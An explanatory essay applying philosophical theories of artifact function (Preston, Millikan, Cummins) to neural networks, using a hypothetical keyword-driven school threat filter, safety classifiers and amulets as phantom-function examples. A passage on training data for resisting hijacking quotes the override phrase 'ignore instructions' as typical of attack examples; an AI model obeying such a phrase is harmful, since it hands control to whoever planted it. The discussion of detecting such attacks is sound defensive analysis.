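# Phantom functions and neural network components that never learned their task

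## Functions of artifacts and how networks are trained

An artifact is a thing that people make or adapt for use, and its function is, roughly, what it is for. Philosophers disagree about what gives an artifact its function, and the disagreement is clearest for artifacts that do not work. Amulets, for example, are for warding off evil, but none of them can do it. The philosopher Beth Preston uses the term "phantom function" for a function that things of a kind have although none of them can perform it. Neural networks, the trained programs behind most current AI, raise a similar question because developers often name a network, or part of one, for a task that it may never have learned. Preston's account deals with material culture such as plates and talismans, so applying it to networks extends it beyond its original subject.

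Suppose a company sells schools a filter as a detector of violent threats in students' messages. The filter is supposed to alert staff when it finds a threat, but in training it learned to react only to a list of words, such as "kill", "shoot" and "bomb". It therefore sends an alert for "This homework is going to kill me" but not for "You won't be walking home on Friday".

The filter is invented, but the market is real. O'Daffer and Bloss (2025), in *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth*, found 14 companies that sell monitoring of students' online activity, 10 of which advertise automated flagging by AI. In Lawrence, Kansas, one such product produced more than 1,200 alerts in ten months, and school officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues, according to an Associated Press analysis in Fortune (2025). That does not show that the product reacts to words alone. A research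 classifier that really did see only words comes from Chen, Beland and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Platform Violence Detection on Social Media*. It took account of which words occurred in a post and ignored their order. On a test set with equal numbers of violent and non-violent posts it was right 73.6% of the time, and it often missed threats in euphemisms or coded language. (It was a simple statistical model, not a neural network.)

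The obvious candidate for the invented filter's function is detecting threats. The company built it and the schools bought it for that purpose. Its name also fits, since many artifacts are named after what they are for. *Produced to Use* gives "screwdriver", "computer" and "paperclip" as examples. The filter's silence about Friday counts as a failure only if detecting threats is its function. But the filter does not detect threats, and calling it a detector may just repeat the sales pitch.

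"Reacting to words" at least describes what the filter does, and it is the right description for predicting the next alert. It also fits the philosopher Robert Cummins's theory, in which a part's function is what it contributes to a capacity of a larger system, here the school's alerting system. But if the filter's function is to react to words, then it is working perfectly.

One can also argue that the filter has no function. Some theories tie function to a history in which people or nature copied earlier items for an effect those items had, and no earlier version of this filter ever detected a threat. Ruth Millikan, whose work is the model for such theories, adds that a maker's intention can give a new device a function even if the device fails, so the argument works only if that second route is left out, as Preston does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* entry notes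 that theorists who leave out designers' intentions may have to accept that an unsuccessful first prototype has no function. That is tolerable for a gadget that never leaves the workshop, but harder to accept for things that people go on making and buying, such as the talismans and ineffective medicines the entry mentions.

### What talk of function is meant to do

One way to choose between the answers is to ask what people use the word "function" for. Artiga's *A Dual-Aspect Theory of Artifact Function* lists three things that a theory of function should account for, whether the function belongs to a heart or a laptop fan.

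A thing's function is what it is for, as distinct from anything else it happens to do. The spinning blades of a laptop fan regularly produce both cooling and a hum, but only cooling is the fan's function.

An artifact's function also sets a standard that the artifact can fail to meet. A fan that has stopped turning is still supposed to cool the computer, so its owner can complain that it doesn't. Baker (2009), in *The Metaphysics of Malfunction*, uses the example of car brakes. Their function is to reduce the car's speed, so if a driver presses the pedal and the car doesn't slow down, the brakes have malfunctioned. Even a complete description of what the brakes did would not include the judgment that they malfunctioned.

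An item's function helps to explain why it exists and has the shape it has. Manufacturers put a fan in a laptop because it cools the machine, and the fan's hum does not help to explain why it is there.

"Reacting to words" does the second of these jobs badly, because it doesn't count the filter as failing when it misses a threat. "None" gives no standard for failure either. "Detecting threats" gives one, but has trouble explaining why the filter exists. Fans exist because they cool, but detecting threats cannot be the reason the filter exists. At most, it exists because people want threats detected and believe that it detects them. The question for theories of phantom functions is whether that is enough to give the filter a function.

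### How a network gets its weights

Ordinary training can produce such a filter even when its makers are careful and honest.

A neural network is a long calculation that turns an input (a message, encoded as numbers) into an output (say, a probability that the message is a threat). The calculation contains a great many adjustable numbers, the weights. Developers do not set these by hand. They choose an architecture, which is the layout of the calculation: what gets multiplied and added, in what order. They collect data, here messages with a label, "threat" or "harmless", on each. And they choose a loss function, a formula that gives a high score when the network's output is far from the label and a low one when it is close. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, give the standard recipe for a text classifier, which is to make the average loss over the training examples as small as possible.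 That average is

$$L(w) = \frac{\ell_1(w) + \ell_2(w) + \dots + \ell_N(w)}{N}$$

Here w stands for all the weights, N is the number of labelled texts, and ℓ_1(w), ℓ_2(w) and so on are the losses on each text in turn. The aim of training is to find the weights that minimize L.

Gradient descent is the usual way to find weights that give a low average loss. The gradient shows how fast the loss would change if each weight were increased slightly on its own. The training program moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, recalculates the gradient, and repeats many thousands of times.

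A toy version of the filter with one weight shows what can go wrong. Suppose that 100 training messages contain the word "kill", of which 90 are labelled "threat" and 10 "harmless", and that the filter's single weight is for that word. When the weight is zero, the filter gives any message with the word a 50% probability of being a threat. Under the usual loss for yes-or-no labels, each example pushes the weight by the difference between its label (1 or 0) and the current probability. The 90 threats each push it up by 0.5 and the 10 harmless messages each push it down by 0.5, for a net upward push of 40. The pushes balance only when the probability reaches 90%, where 90 × 0.1 upwards equals 10 × 0.9 downwards. After that, the filter gives every message containing "kill" a 90% probability of being a threat, even if the message is about homework. The arithmetic uses only the labels and the presence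 of a word that usually went with one of them, so nothing in it refers to threats themselves.

Real training sets are lopsided in the same way. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) describes this in data for teaching AI systems to resist hijacking. Phrases such as "ignore instructions" are common in the attack examples and rare in the harmless ones, so gradient descent favours spotting the phrase over judging the threat. One remedy is to balance the data. The technical report *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), from the company Astroware AI, pairs harmful examples with harmless ones that keep the topic and vocabulary and change only the intent. In the toy filter, equal numbers of harmless and threatening messages with "kill" would cancel out and leave the weight at zero. A larger network would then have to use some other feature of the messages to tell them apart.

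Training may still produce the wrong function. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of language models to tell malicious prompts from harmless ones, using 18 datasets. He scored them by AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). For one Llama model, the score was 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same datasets, but 0.912 when he held out each dataset in turn for testing. Many of the datasets were all malicious or all harmless, so the classifier had gained part of its higher score by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. It had also learned something about attacks, since 0.912 is well above guessing.

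A shortcut in the training data also does not prove that a network uses it. In a standard collection of sentence pairs, the word "never" is associated with the label "contradiction", but Ravuru and Srivastava point out that this alone does not show that a network trained on those pairs relies on the word. They tested for reliance by rewriting texts to remove a suspect pattern while keeping the meaning, then checking whether the network's output changed. Of ten such patterns, the language network BERT relied on nine and a close relative, RoBERTa, on six. On a different task, judging whether reviews are positive or negative, they found no reliance on the patterns they tested.

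A part inside a network is even less certain to learn its intended task. The loss usually scores only the final output, and training adjusts each internal weight according to its effect on that output. Calling one module the "threat detector" doesn't change how its weights are adjusted. The rest of the network may lower the loss without the module's help, and the module may end up doing some other job or next to nothing. Developers can give a part its own labels and loss, but it then has only the same limited guarantee as the toy filter.

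### Copies, types and tokens

After training, the weights are a file of numbers that a computer can copy exactly. Astroware AI released its classifier as open weights, which means anyone can download and run it. Philosophers call a kind of item a type and a single item of that kind a token. The filter as a product is a type, and the copy on one school's server is a token.

When a hammer fails, the fault is often in that individual hammer, such as a cracked handle, and not in others of the same design. A single copy of a network can also fail this way, through a damaged file or a wrong setting. But anything that training never put into the weights is missing from every exact copy. If the filter cannot recognise a veiled threat in Kansas, the same version cannot recognise it anywhere else, and reinstalling it will not help.

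### Components, safety classifiers and two error rates

A component is any part of a network or AI product that someone can single out and test. It may be a neuron (one small step of the calculation), a layer (a row of neurons that work on the same input), an expert module (a sub-network that handles only some inputs) or a separate model that runs beside the main one. A component's containing system is the larger whole that it helps to work.

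A safety classifier labels text or internal activity so that something harmful can be stopped or reviewed. Some are complete models, and some are probes, small classifiers that read a larger network's activity. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes a safety classifier that checks each request before a chatbot answers. Many safety classifiers compute a risk score and compare it with a threshold, as *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) explains, and the system filters whatever scores above it. A component's declared function is the task that developers state for it, in its name or documentation. Sometimes the statement is part of the product. For example, *Paved with True Intents* (2026) prints the instructions for one classifier, which tell a language model that it is a safety classifier and must answer "harmful" or "safe", but do not make its answers correct.

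Two numbers are needed to describe a classifier's performance. If 20 of 100 messages are harmful, a classifier might flag 15 of those and 8 of the 80 harmless ones. Its true-positive rate, the share of harmful messages it flags, is then 15 out of 20, or 75%. Its false-positive rate, the share of harmless messages it flags, is 8 out of 80, or 10%. Lowering the threshold for flagging a message never lowers either rate. A classifier that flagged messages at random would have roughly equal rates, so the gap between them indicates how well a classifier distinguishes harmful messages from harmless ones. Both rates also depend on who labeled the messages. *GLiGuard* (2026) attributes a substantial share of its classifier's apparent errors to ambiguous or doubtful labels.

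The false-positive rate differs from the share of alerts that turn out to be false. In the small count, that share is 8 out of 23, about 35%, but it rises sharply when harmful messages are rare. Chen and colleagues found 243 violent posts among 30,000. A classifier with the same two rates would flag about 182 of those and nearly 3,000 harmless posts, so about 94% of its alerts would be false. The Kansas figure of almost two-thirds is a share of alerts, so it is compatible with a low false-positive rate.

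False positives can hint at what a classifier reacts to. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025) recounts that early versions of Google's Perspective API, a tool for scoring comments, rated comments as more toxic when they mentioned words like "Muslim" or "gay". *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that two AI models called a harmless meme hateful, apparently because it contained the word "Jewish". That explanation is based on the models' own justifications, which may not reflect what drove the verdict. A classifier that overreacts to a word may still recognise many real cases.

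For the school filter, and for any component with a task in its name, the way to a verdict runs through four questions, in this order:

1. What is the declared function?
2. Is there a history of copying and use that gives the component a proper function, something it is supposed to do whatever its makers say?
3. What does the component actually do in its containing system?
4. If it does not do what it is supposed to do, what kind of failure is this: a fault in one copy, a defect that a better version could cure, or a function that nothing of the kind can perform?

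## Preston's two kinds of function

On Preston's view of artifacts, "detecting threats" and "reacting to words" need not compete as answers to what the school filter's function is, because the word "function" covers two different things and one artifact can have both. A thing's proper function is what things of its kind are supposed to do, and its system function is what it actually contributes to some larger system. Preston built these notions from Millikan's and Cummins's theories, which Allen, in a review of Preston's book *A Philosophy of Material Culture*, describes as the two poles of the debate among English-speaking philosophers.

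### Cummins and the working of a system

In the early 1970s most philosophers of science assumed that a thing's function explains why it is there. Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, argued that this is wrong about hearts. An artificial pump would also circulate the blood, so an animal's need for circulation cannot explain why it has a heart in particular. The heart is there because of the animal's genetic plan, and mutations alter that plan regardless of what the resulting organ does.

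Cummins allowed that artifacts are different. If someone asks why a sundial has an upright piece, "to cast a shadow that shows the time" is a good answer, because it gives the designer's reason for putting it there. But he added that even here, the cause is the designer's belief that the piece would cast a useful shadow. Actual shadows matter only indirectly, for instance if the designer had seen another sundial work.

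Cummins argued that scientists use functions to explain how a larger system does what it does. His plainest example is an assembly line. The line can turn out a finished product because each worker or machine can do one task and the tasks follow a certain order. A worker can do many other things, but his function on the line is whatever we have to mention to explain how the line makes the product.

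Under the general definition, an item x has the function of doing F in a system s if x can do F in s, and if a good explanation of how s performs some larger task G relies on x's ability to do F. For the heart, F is pumping, s is the circulatory system and G is carrying food, oxygen and waste around the body. The heart also makes a noise, but that is not its function in this system because the noise doesn't help explain how the system performs G.

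Cummins held that an analysis is interesting when the parts' abilities are simpler than the whole's and different in kind, and when the parts must be organised in a complicated way to produce the whole's abilities. He admitted that this is a matter of degree. Thumping would seem to be a function of the heart if we explained the noise of the whole circulatory system by the noises of its parts, but he thought such an explanation hardly worth giving.

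A thing's origin makes no difference to this kind of function. Cummins imagines a stone that fell from a ruined building and lodged in a mosaic of the zodiac, where local people have used it as a sundial for centuries. Its function is to tell the time, even though nobody put it there for that purpose.

On Cummins's account, though, a thing must be able to do a job to have that job as its function, so nothing can malfunction. As MacIntyre (2015) explains in *Material Culture and Technological Determinism*, a deformed lump of tissue that cannot pump is not a malfunctioning heart on this account. It contributes nothing to circulation, so it doesn't have the function. Cummins saw that people talk about artifacts differently, and he granted in a footnote that it can be proper to say a device's function is to prevent accidents even though it can't prevent any. He set such talk aside because it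 depends on what designers or users intend. The things scientists most need to analyse, such as brains, have no designers, and he thought that real and intended function may well differ in social institutions and "complex computers".

By this definition detecting threats can't be the school filter's function, because the filter can't detect them.

### Millikan and the history of a kind

Millikan asks why things of a certain kind exist and what they are therefore supposed to do. She coined the term "proper function" in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984). She explains in *Biofunctions* (2002) that "proper" comes from the Latin *proprius*, "one's own". A proper function is a thing's own function, which need not be good or useful.

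Millikan's definition starts from copying. One item is a copy of another in some respect if a difference in the original would have led to a matching difference in the copy. A photocopy qualifies because a different word on the original page would have produced a different word on the copy. Hearts are not copied directly from other hearts, but they grow under the control of genes that are copies of earlier genes, and Millikan counts that as reproduction too. A direct proper function is an effect that earlier members of the family had and that helps explain why later members exist. Pumping blood helped animals with hearts survive and pass on the genes for them, so pumping is the heart's direct proper function.

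Items with the relevant trait must also have done better than actual rivals without it. MacIntyre gives the example of spear points. Someone may sharpen a stone on purpose, but we can't say that people have selected the sharpened kind until it begins to displace stones that just happen to have an edge. (Gradient descent also favours some weights over others, though whether that is selection in Millikan's sense is a separate question.)

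Because the function comes from the ancestors, an item can have it without being able to perform it. A deaf ear is still for hearing. Success can even be rare. Most sperm never meet an egg, but their function is still to fertilize one. An item in perfect condition may also fail because its surroundings lack something that its ancestors relied on. Millikan regards allowing for such failures as a main advantage of defining functions by history. *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989) argues that definitions without history cannot account for items that are unable to perform their functions.

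A drawback of this account is that a thing without ancestors has no direct proper function. Millikan therefore adds derived proper functions, which a thing gets from whatever produced it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives her favourite example, a chameleon that turns a new shade of brown. The shade has no history, but the mechanism in the skin that produced it does, and that mechanism's function is to match the animal to its surroundings. The new shade therefore has the derived function of camouflage.

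Millikan treats human intentions the way she treats the chameleon's skin. The function of an intention is to bring about what the person intends. If someone sets out to make a can opener, the result has the derived function of opening cans, even if it works on a new principle or doesn't work at all. An ordinary can opener gets this function from both its ancestors and its maker's intention, while a new invention gets its function only from its maker's intention.

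### Why a wing is like a spoon

In her 1998 paper "Why Is a Wing Like a Spoon?", Preston argued that neither theory could replace the other. She starts from the kinds of explanation they serve. As MacIntyre quotes her, system function goes with explanations that break a system's capacities down into those of its parts, and proper function goes with causal histories of "why a thing is there in the first place".

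An example about plates from Preston's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows the difference. There are plates in the kitchen because people have long used plates to hold food and have gone on making them. The windowsill is dry after someone waters the fern because there is a plate under the pot. Both explanations mention something that plates do, but neither explains both facts.

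The plate under the fern resembles an exaptation, the term Stephen Jay Gould and Elisabeth Vrba proposed in 1982 for a trait whose present use is not what it evolved for. Preston thinks the same thing happens far more often with artifacts. For example, a plastic drink bottle hung from a branch makes a good bird feeder, although manufacturers had been copying such bottles to hold drinks.

Exaptation is awkward for a purely historical theory, because the present use has no history behind it. Preston charged Millikan with stretching her theory to cover such cases. At first, an item could have a derived function only if a device produced it, as the chameleon's skin produces the brown. In the wider version, as Preston read it, the device only had to use the item. Glasses have the direct proper function of correcting vision, and they use noses to do it, so noses would have the derived proper function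 of holding up glasses. A nose that glasses slide off would then fail to do what noses are supposed to do, which is hard to believe.

Preston concluded that Millikan faced a dilemma. If she kept the wider notion, proper functions would be everywhere and would no longer mark what a thing is supposed to do. If she gave it up, her theory would exclude exaptations and most functions of artifacts, since people are always finding new uses for artifacts. Preston recommended giving it up and accepting system functions alongside proper functions. Supporting glasses is then a system function of the nose, and there is nothing wrong with a nose that can't support them.

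Anyone who accepts two kinds of function needs a way to tell which kind a speaker means. *An Alternative to Conceptual Analysis* describes a test from Millikan and the philosopher Karen Neander, in which talk of function is about proper function if it is used to put an item in a category such as "heart". Preston's two kinds of explanation provide another test. Someone who asks how the filter came to flag a message about homework is asking about its system function, while someone who asks why schools have such filters is asking for a history, which may or may not give the filter a proper function.

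In *How to be a function pluralist*, Garson rejects the idea that each theory of function suits its own branches of biology, and recommends pluralism within each branch. Preston's treatment of artifacts is closer to his recommendation, since she applies both notions of function to the same plate.

### Millikan's reply

Millikan replied in 1999 that Preston had misread her and that she was already a "staunch pluralist" (quoted in MacIntyre). Noses may have an "expanded" function in relation to glasses, but she had never counted expanded functions as proper functions. She also thought that Preston had tied system functions too closely to exaptation. The heart evolved to pump blood, and pumping is also its contribution to the circulatory system, so people can accept system functions whatever they think about exaptation.

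Millikan seems to be right that she is a pluralist about function. In *Biofunctions* she points out that she had been calling Cummins's aims different from hers since 1989, and she describes his notion of function as equally legitimate. In the same essay she lists Preston's paper among works that overlook or misunderstand derived functions. If expanded functions are not proper functions, the example of the nose does not count against her theory. But then exapted traits have only the kind of function that Cummins described, which is how Preston had wanted to classify them. Millikan was defining exaptations that way by 2002, so the two philosophers agree on this point more than the tone of their exchange suggests.

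They still differed over how much system functions can explain on their own. Millikan's example in *Biofunctions* is a washing machine, which cleans clothes but also rattles the dishes in the cupboard. Cummins's method can explain either effect. The machine's structure also doesn't determine which inputs count as normal. Modern washers aren't meant to be filled with hot water from a bucket, but washers in the 1920s were. Someone therefore has to choose which capacity to explain and under what conditions. Millikan argued that, for living things, only proper functions can keep that choice from being arbitrary.

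That is a good reason to keep proper functions, as Preston does. It is less pressing for artifacts, because people often have the designs, as MacIntyre notes. But it does mean that a claim about a system function is incomplete until someone specifies the system and the capacity.

The other disagreement mattered more for artifacts. Millikan thought Preston had given users too much weight. In her view, an artifact's derived function comes from its maker, so a can opener that nobody ever uses is still for opening cans. MacIntyre sides with her. But showing that Preston was wrong about noses doesn't show that a maker's intention is enough to give a thing a function.

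### Patterns of use

In *A Philosophy of Material Culture* (2013), Preston argued that a designer's intention is not enough to give an artifact a proper function. She kept Millikan's direct proper functions and dropped the derived ones.

If intentions give artifacts their functions, we need to know whose intentions count. Allen mentions designers, producers and users, who may want different things, and adds that people who work together may have no single intention that governs the result. Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas, two Dutch philosophers of technology, give the main role to designers. In their theory, a designer works out a plan for using the artifact, and users learn it from the designer or from one another.

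Preston thinks this is an idealised picture of how people learn what things are for. Hardly anyone who can use a toaster got a plan from its designer. People watch somebody else, guess, or press the lever and see what happens. Children grow up around people who use wastepaper baskets, and learn what the baskets are for by joining in.

She also denies that intentions come before functions. People who grow up with plates learn to want plates and to make them, and only someone who knows both plates and potted plants can think of putting a plate under a pot. In her view, purposes and functions come out of the same social process, so it makes little sense to ask which came first.

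This argument shows that intentions depend on the surrounding culture, but not that they have no effect on function. An engineer may learn all she knows about can openers from existing ones and still intend something new, and Millikan could reply that this intention gives the new device its function. Preston has a stronger case where users depart from the designer's plan. MacIntyre lists old irons used as bookends, spittoons used as doorstops, and pipe cleaners used as craft material. Such things can get a new function without any change in what their designers intended.

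According to Preston, the proper function of a kind of thing is what people regularly do with it, where this use contributes significantly to demand and so keeps the thing in production. To find an item's proper function, she advises looking at where and under what conditions people acquire such items, and above all at what they do with them afterwards. One person who keeps a plate under a fern doesn't affect the production of plates. But if enough people buy pipe cleaners to make toy animals, and factories make more pipe cleaners as a result, then craft is one of the proper functions of pipe cleaners. Because she emphasizes use, Preston can later give amulets a proper function even though they don't work.

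Preston denies that a designer's intentions can settle the function of a kind of thing. She allows that people have purposes when they buy and use things. A pattern of use would be hard even to describe without mentioning purposes, since "cleaning a pipe" and "making a toy animal" both name them.

Allen doubts that there is such a thing as proper function. People use screwdrivers for all sorts of jobs, and he thinks an artifact is good for anything anyone can do well with it. That is a fair description of how people use screwdrivers, but it does not explain their complaints. A buyer can return a new screwdriver if the tip snaps on the first screw, but probably not if it snaps while prising up a floorboard. Proper function can explain why only the first breakage counts against the screwdriver, without limiting what people may do with it.

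### New inventions and Play-Doh

If proper function depends on a history of use and reproduction, the first item of a new kind cannot have a proper function, and Preston accepts this consequence. In her chapter in the collection *Doing Things with Things*, she examines the claim that an artifact has, at least initially, whatever function its designer intends. She argues that this claim causes serious problems for a theory of function and that a workable theory can do without it.

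If the first can opener of an entirely new design opens cans, it has a system function in the inventor's kitchen. If it doesn't, it has no function of either kind, a result that Vermaas and Houkes had raised as a difficulty for historical theories. The inventor can still be disappointed that her plan failed, but the device is not malfunctioning, because devices of its kind are not yet supposed to do anything.

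Now suppose the opener works, the neighbours want one, and a firm starts making them. The firm keeps making more because people use the copies to open cans. Opening cans has become the proper function of this kind of opener. If one of the firm's openers has a blunt wheel and can't cut, it is malfunctioning, though a first prototype with the same blunt wheel would not have been. No exact sale marks the change, because Preston requires only that use contribute "significantly" to demand.

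Preston's account has some odd results. MacIntyre mentions the International Space Station, which nobody has ever copied, so it has no proper function as a whole, although its bolts and pumps, which are of familiar kinds, presumably do. Preston can reply that the station has plenty of system functions, which are enough to explain how it works and what each part does. But they are not enough to justify saying that the station as a whole is failing to do what it is supposed to do. To say that, people would have to appeal to its designers' plans or to the agreements between the countries that built it.

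Preston argues that designers' intentions can't be enough to settle function, because designers could then never be wrong about the functions of what they make. Her opponents can partly accept that consequence. A designer can be wrong about whether her can opener works, they might say, but she is still the authority on what it is for. It is harder to believe that she remains the authority after other people have put it to their own uses.

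Play-Doh is a good example of such a takeover. It was first a putty for cleaning wallpaper, and a member of the inventor's family later turned it into a children's toy. On Preston's account, the first batch had no proper function, though it had a system function if it cleaned a wall. Cleaning wallpaper became the putty's proper function once people were buying it for that and the makers were producing more to meet the demand. When children first modelled with it, it gained a new system function in their play, but its proper function was still cleaning. Modelling became a proper function too when people began to buy it as a toy and this kept it in production.

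MacIntyre says that cleaning wallpaper and being a toy both have a claim to be Play-Doh's function, and that the toy use is more recent and more successful. If hardly anyone now buys Play-Doh to clean wallpaper, that use does nothing to keep it in production, which suggests that the old function has lapsed. But cleaning is still part of the history that led to the Play-Doh sold today. Anyone who bases function on history has to decide how much of that history counts, and the Play-Doh example alone doesn't settle the question.

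The putty example shows that a product need not keep the function its inventor had in mind. It doesn't prove that designers' intentions never matter. Whoever first sold the putty as a toy intended it to be a toy, and a defender of intentions can say that this was enough to give it the new function.

### Four combinations

An item's proper function depends on its history, and its system function depends on what it contributes now, so it can have both, only one, or neither. Whether it has a system function also depends on the system that contains it, so each example in the table includes a containing system.

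| | Has a system function | Has no system function |
|---|---|---|
| **Has a proper function** | A plate with food on it, at a meal | A toaster with a burnt-out element, at breakfast |
| **Has no proper function** | A shell from the beach that holds down papers, on a desk | A first attempt at a new kind of can opener that has never opened a can, in a kitchen |

An item can gain or lose a system function when the system containing it changes. The toaster contributes nothing to making breakfast, but it would gain a system function if someone used it to prop open the kitchen door. Its proper function would still be to make toast.

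An item in the top left cell may also have two different functions. A plate under a fern is still for holding food, but there it serves to catch water. The school filter might be a similar case. Its system function is to react to words, and its proper function, if it has one, could still be to detect threats.

An amulet seems to belong in the same cell as the toaster. But a repairer could fix the toaster, and other toasters make toast.

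## What makes a function a phantom

*The Problem of Phantom Functions* (Holm, 2017) describes phantom functions as ones that people associate with a kind of artifact that is structurally incapable of performing them. For example, people associate amulets with warding off evil, but no repair could make an amulet do that. The word "associate" leaves open whether warding off evil is the amulet's proper function or whether its owners are wrong about what it is for. Preston has answered that question differently at different times.

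### Amulets, mirrors and bug zappers

One of Artiga's examples is the nazar, an eye-shaped amulet that people around the world use as protection against the evil eye, the harm supposedly caused by an envious look. Since there is no evil eye, nothing can protect anyone from it. *Phantom Functions and the Evolutionary Theory of Artefact Proper Function* (Parsons, 2019) discusses mirrors used in feng shui, the Chinese practice of arranging rooms and buildings to suit the flow of an energy called qi. The mirrors are for deflecting qi, but none of them can do it.

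According to a sceptical account from Camphor Press, businesses in financial trouble commonly call in a feng shui expert, who charges a fee and sells them aids such as mirrors for redirecting qi. At one office, the expert insisted on expensive potted plants, including oversized palms that made a dark, stuffy room more cramped. When the palms died for lack of sunlight, he said this proved the qi problems were worse than he had thought and proposed more remedies.

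Bug zappers are a possible example of a phantom function that involves nothing supernatural. A lamp attracts insects to an electrified grid, which kills them. Artiga reports Preston's suggestion that zappers are supposed to reduce the number of mosquitoes nearby, though some evidence indicates that they do this badly and may even increase the number. Whether this is a phantom function depends partly on how good the evidence is, since an inefficient device can still perform its function to some degree. It also depends on which effect we call the function, because every working zapper kills insects but perhaps none can reduce the number of mosquitoes nearby.

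### Why past success cannot explain amulets

Phantom functions are a problem for theories that, like Millikan's, base proper function on what earlier items did. Parsons gives a version for artifacts, which he calls the evolutionary theory. On this theory, an artifact's proper function is the effect that explains why people reproduced past items of its type. He thinks Preston's own 1998 paper on wings and spoons presents the theory most clearly.

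Applied to amulets, the theory leads to an awkward conclusion:

1. An artifact's proper function is the effect of earlier items that explains why people reproduced them.
2. An effect that never happened cannot explain why people reproduced anything.
3. No amulet has ever warded off evil.
4. So warding off evil is not the proper function of amulets.

Anyone who thinks amulets really are for warding off evil has to reject the first premise, because the other two are hard to deny. Millikan's allowance for failure doesn't help, because no amulet has an ancestor that warded off evil. MacIntyre points out that historical theories can excuse an item's failure only if some of its ancestors succeeded.

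Amulets have a history that explains why they exist, but it is a history of what people believed and did. People have kept making them for centuries because of a false belief. Belief also helped to explain Cummins's sundial, but its role there is easy to overlook because the belief was true.

Philosophers still defend the historical approach despite such cases. In *Artifacts and Their Functions*, Eaton argues that the common view, on which an artifact's function depends on its maker's intentions, is "fatally flawed". Eaton also rejects theories based on current uses or capacities, and recommends Millikan's biological model for artifacts instead. But if neither intentions nor current capacities determine function, it is harder to say what gives an amulet its function.

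### The exchange of 2003

Vermaas and Houkes raised this kind of difficulty in 2003. They set four requirements for a theory of artifact function, which MacIntyre lists in the form given in their later book. The theory should allow artifacts to have both proper and accidental functions, and it should allow for malfunction. There should be some support, for instance from science, for the claim that an item has a given function. Finally, the theory should give novel artifacts the functions they intuitively have.

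Vermaas and Houkes argued that theories based on reproduction, without intentions, fail the fourth requirement. They thought only a theory based on intentions, without reproduction, could meet all four, and they proposed one. Preston's pluralism looked vulnerable to the same criticism. An amulet has no history of warding off evil that could make this its proper function, and it doesn't ward off evil now, so this can't be its system function either.

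Preston (2003), in *Of marigold beer*, replied that intention theories, including theirs, fail the first requirement. A plate under a fern illustrates the kind of problem they can have. Its owner intends it to catch water, just as the potter intended it to hold food. If an intention is enough for a proper function, catching water seems to be as much the plate's proper function as holding food, and the distinction between proper and accidental functions disappears. An intention theorist can rank the potter's intention above the owner's, but then has to explain what happens when a use that began with owners becomes standard, as it did with pipe cleaners.

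Since neither type of theory met all the requirements, Preston suspected that the list was inconsistent. She recommended giving up the fourth requirement and keeping the first to preserve the social aspects of artifact function. As Artiga reads her reply, she also recognised the intuitive force of phantom functions but gave them up because she thought no theory could account for everything.

This reply is reasonable for a lone inventor's gadget, whose purpose only the inventor knows. It is much less convincing for amulets, whose function is highly social. Parents teach it to children, shops sell amulets for it, and an anthropologist who described nazars without mentioning protection would leave out the main thing about them. If a theory of function should preserve the social side of artifacts, it seems that it should address nazars.

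### Preston's criterion of 2013

Ten years later, in her 2013 book, Preston no longer left phantom functions out. According to Parsons, she concluded that they refute the evolutionary theory, which she had done much to clarify. MacIntyre quotes her as saying that the problem is a general one about how any account based on reproduction could work "without appeal to successful performance". Her solution still relies on reproduction but doesn't require success. She proposes that an artifact's proper function is the effect it would need to have for people's use of it to make sense.

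Together with her requirement that the use should drive production, this gives a criterion with three parts. F is a proper function of things of kind K if:

1. people regularly use Ks in a certain way;
2. this use contributes significantly to the demand for Ks, and so keeps people making them;
3. F is the effect that Ks would have to have for this use to make sense.

F is a phantom function if, in addition, no K can do F.

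For artifacts that work, the criterion usually gives the same result as the older theory. People put fans in laptops that would otherwise overheat, which makes sense only if fans cool, and they do. The criterion and the older theory give different results only when things lack the effect that would make sense of their use.

Suppose a family pins a nazar inside a baby's clothes, hangs another over the door of a new house, and buys a replacement when one cracks. Many other families do the same, so workshops keep making nazars. This satisfies the first two parts of the criterion. To apply the third, we have to ask what a nazar would need to do for this behaviour to make sense.

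By the criterion, a nazar's proper function is to protect people from the evil eye. If nazars did this, all of the behaviour would make sense, including the choice of a baby and a new house, which neighbours might envy. Nazars are pretty, but decoration would explain only the one over the door, not the one inside the baby's clothes, where nobody can see it. Nazars probably do comfort the parents, but because the parents think the baby is now safer, so the comfort makes sense only in light of the protection. Since the evil eye doesn't exist, no nazar can protect anyone from it, and protection is therefore a phantom function.

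A nazar can also have other proper functions, which it performs well. Tourists buy nazar key rings as souvenirs, and if they buy enough of them to matter to the workshops, being a souvenir is one such function.

The bug zapper is a similar case. People put it near the patio and turn it on when they sit outside in the evening. If they only wanted to kill insects, they could put it anywhere insects gather. Using it this way makes sense if it leaves fewer mosquitoes to bite them, so reducing mosquitoes is one of its proper functions even if no zapper can do it.

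The difficult part of the criterion is "make sense". An observer could in principle record the behaviour and sales in the first two parts, but the third requires interpretation. Someone who had never heard of the evil eye could watch the family for a year without discovering what the nazar was for. They would have to ask people, and would learn about their beliefs. Preston can accept that people have such beliefs, because she denies only that the intention of any particular designer or user gives the amulet its function. But if beliefs are needed to interpret the pattern, it is fair to ask how much the pattern itself determines the function.

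### Holm's objections

Holm objects that the criterion cannot ground the teleological and normative aspects of proper functions, which he considers part of what makes a function proper. The teleological aspect is that a function is what a thing is there for, and the normative aspect is that it sets a standard the thing can fail to meet.

A laptop fan's function helps to explain why the fan is there. This kind of teleological explanation is a problem for a nazar, an amulet meant to protect against the evil eye. No nazar has ever given that protection, so protection cannot explain why nazars are there. They are there because people use them as if they gave protection.

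Demand for laptop fans depends on their actual effect, since orders would soon stop if the fans stopped cooling. Nazars have never worked, yet people keep ordering them. Preston could reply that factories make fans because they have orders for them, so demand is the direct explanation in both cases. But whether that demand depends on the object's actual effect is a substantial difference if functions are supposed to explain why things exist.

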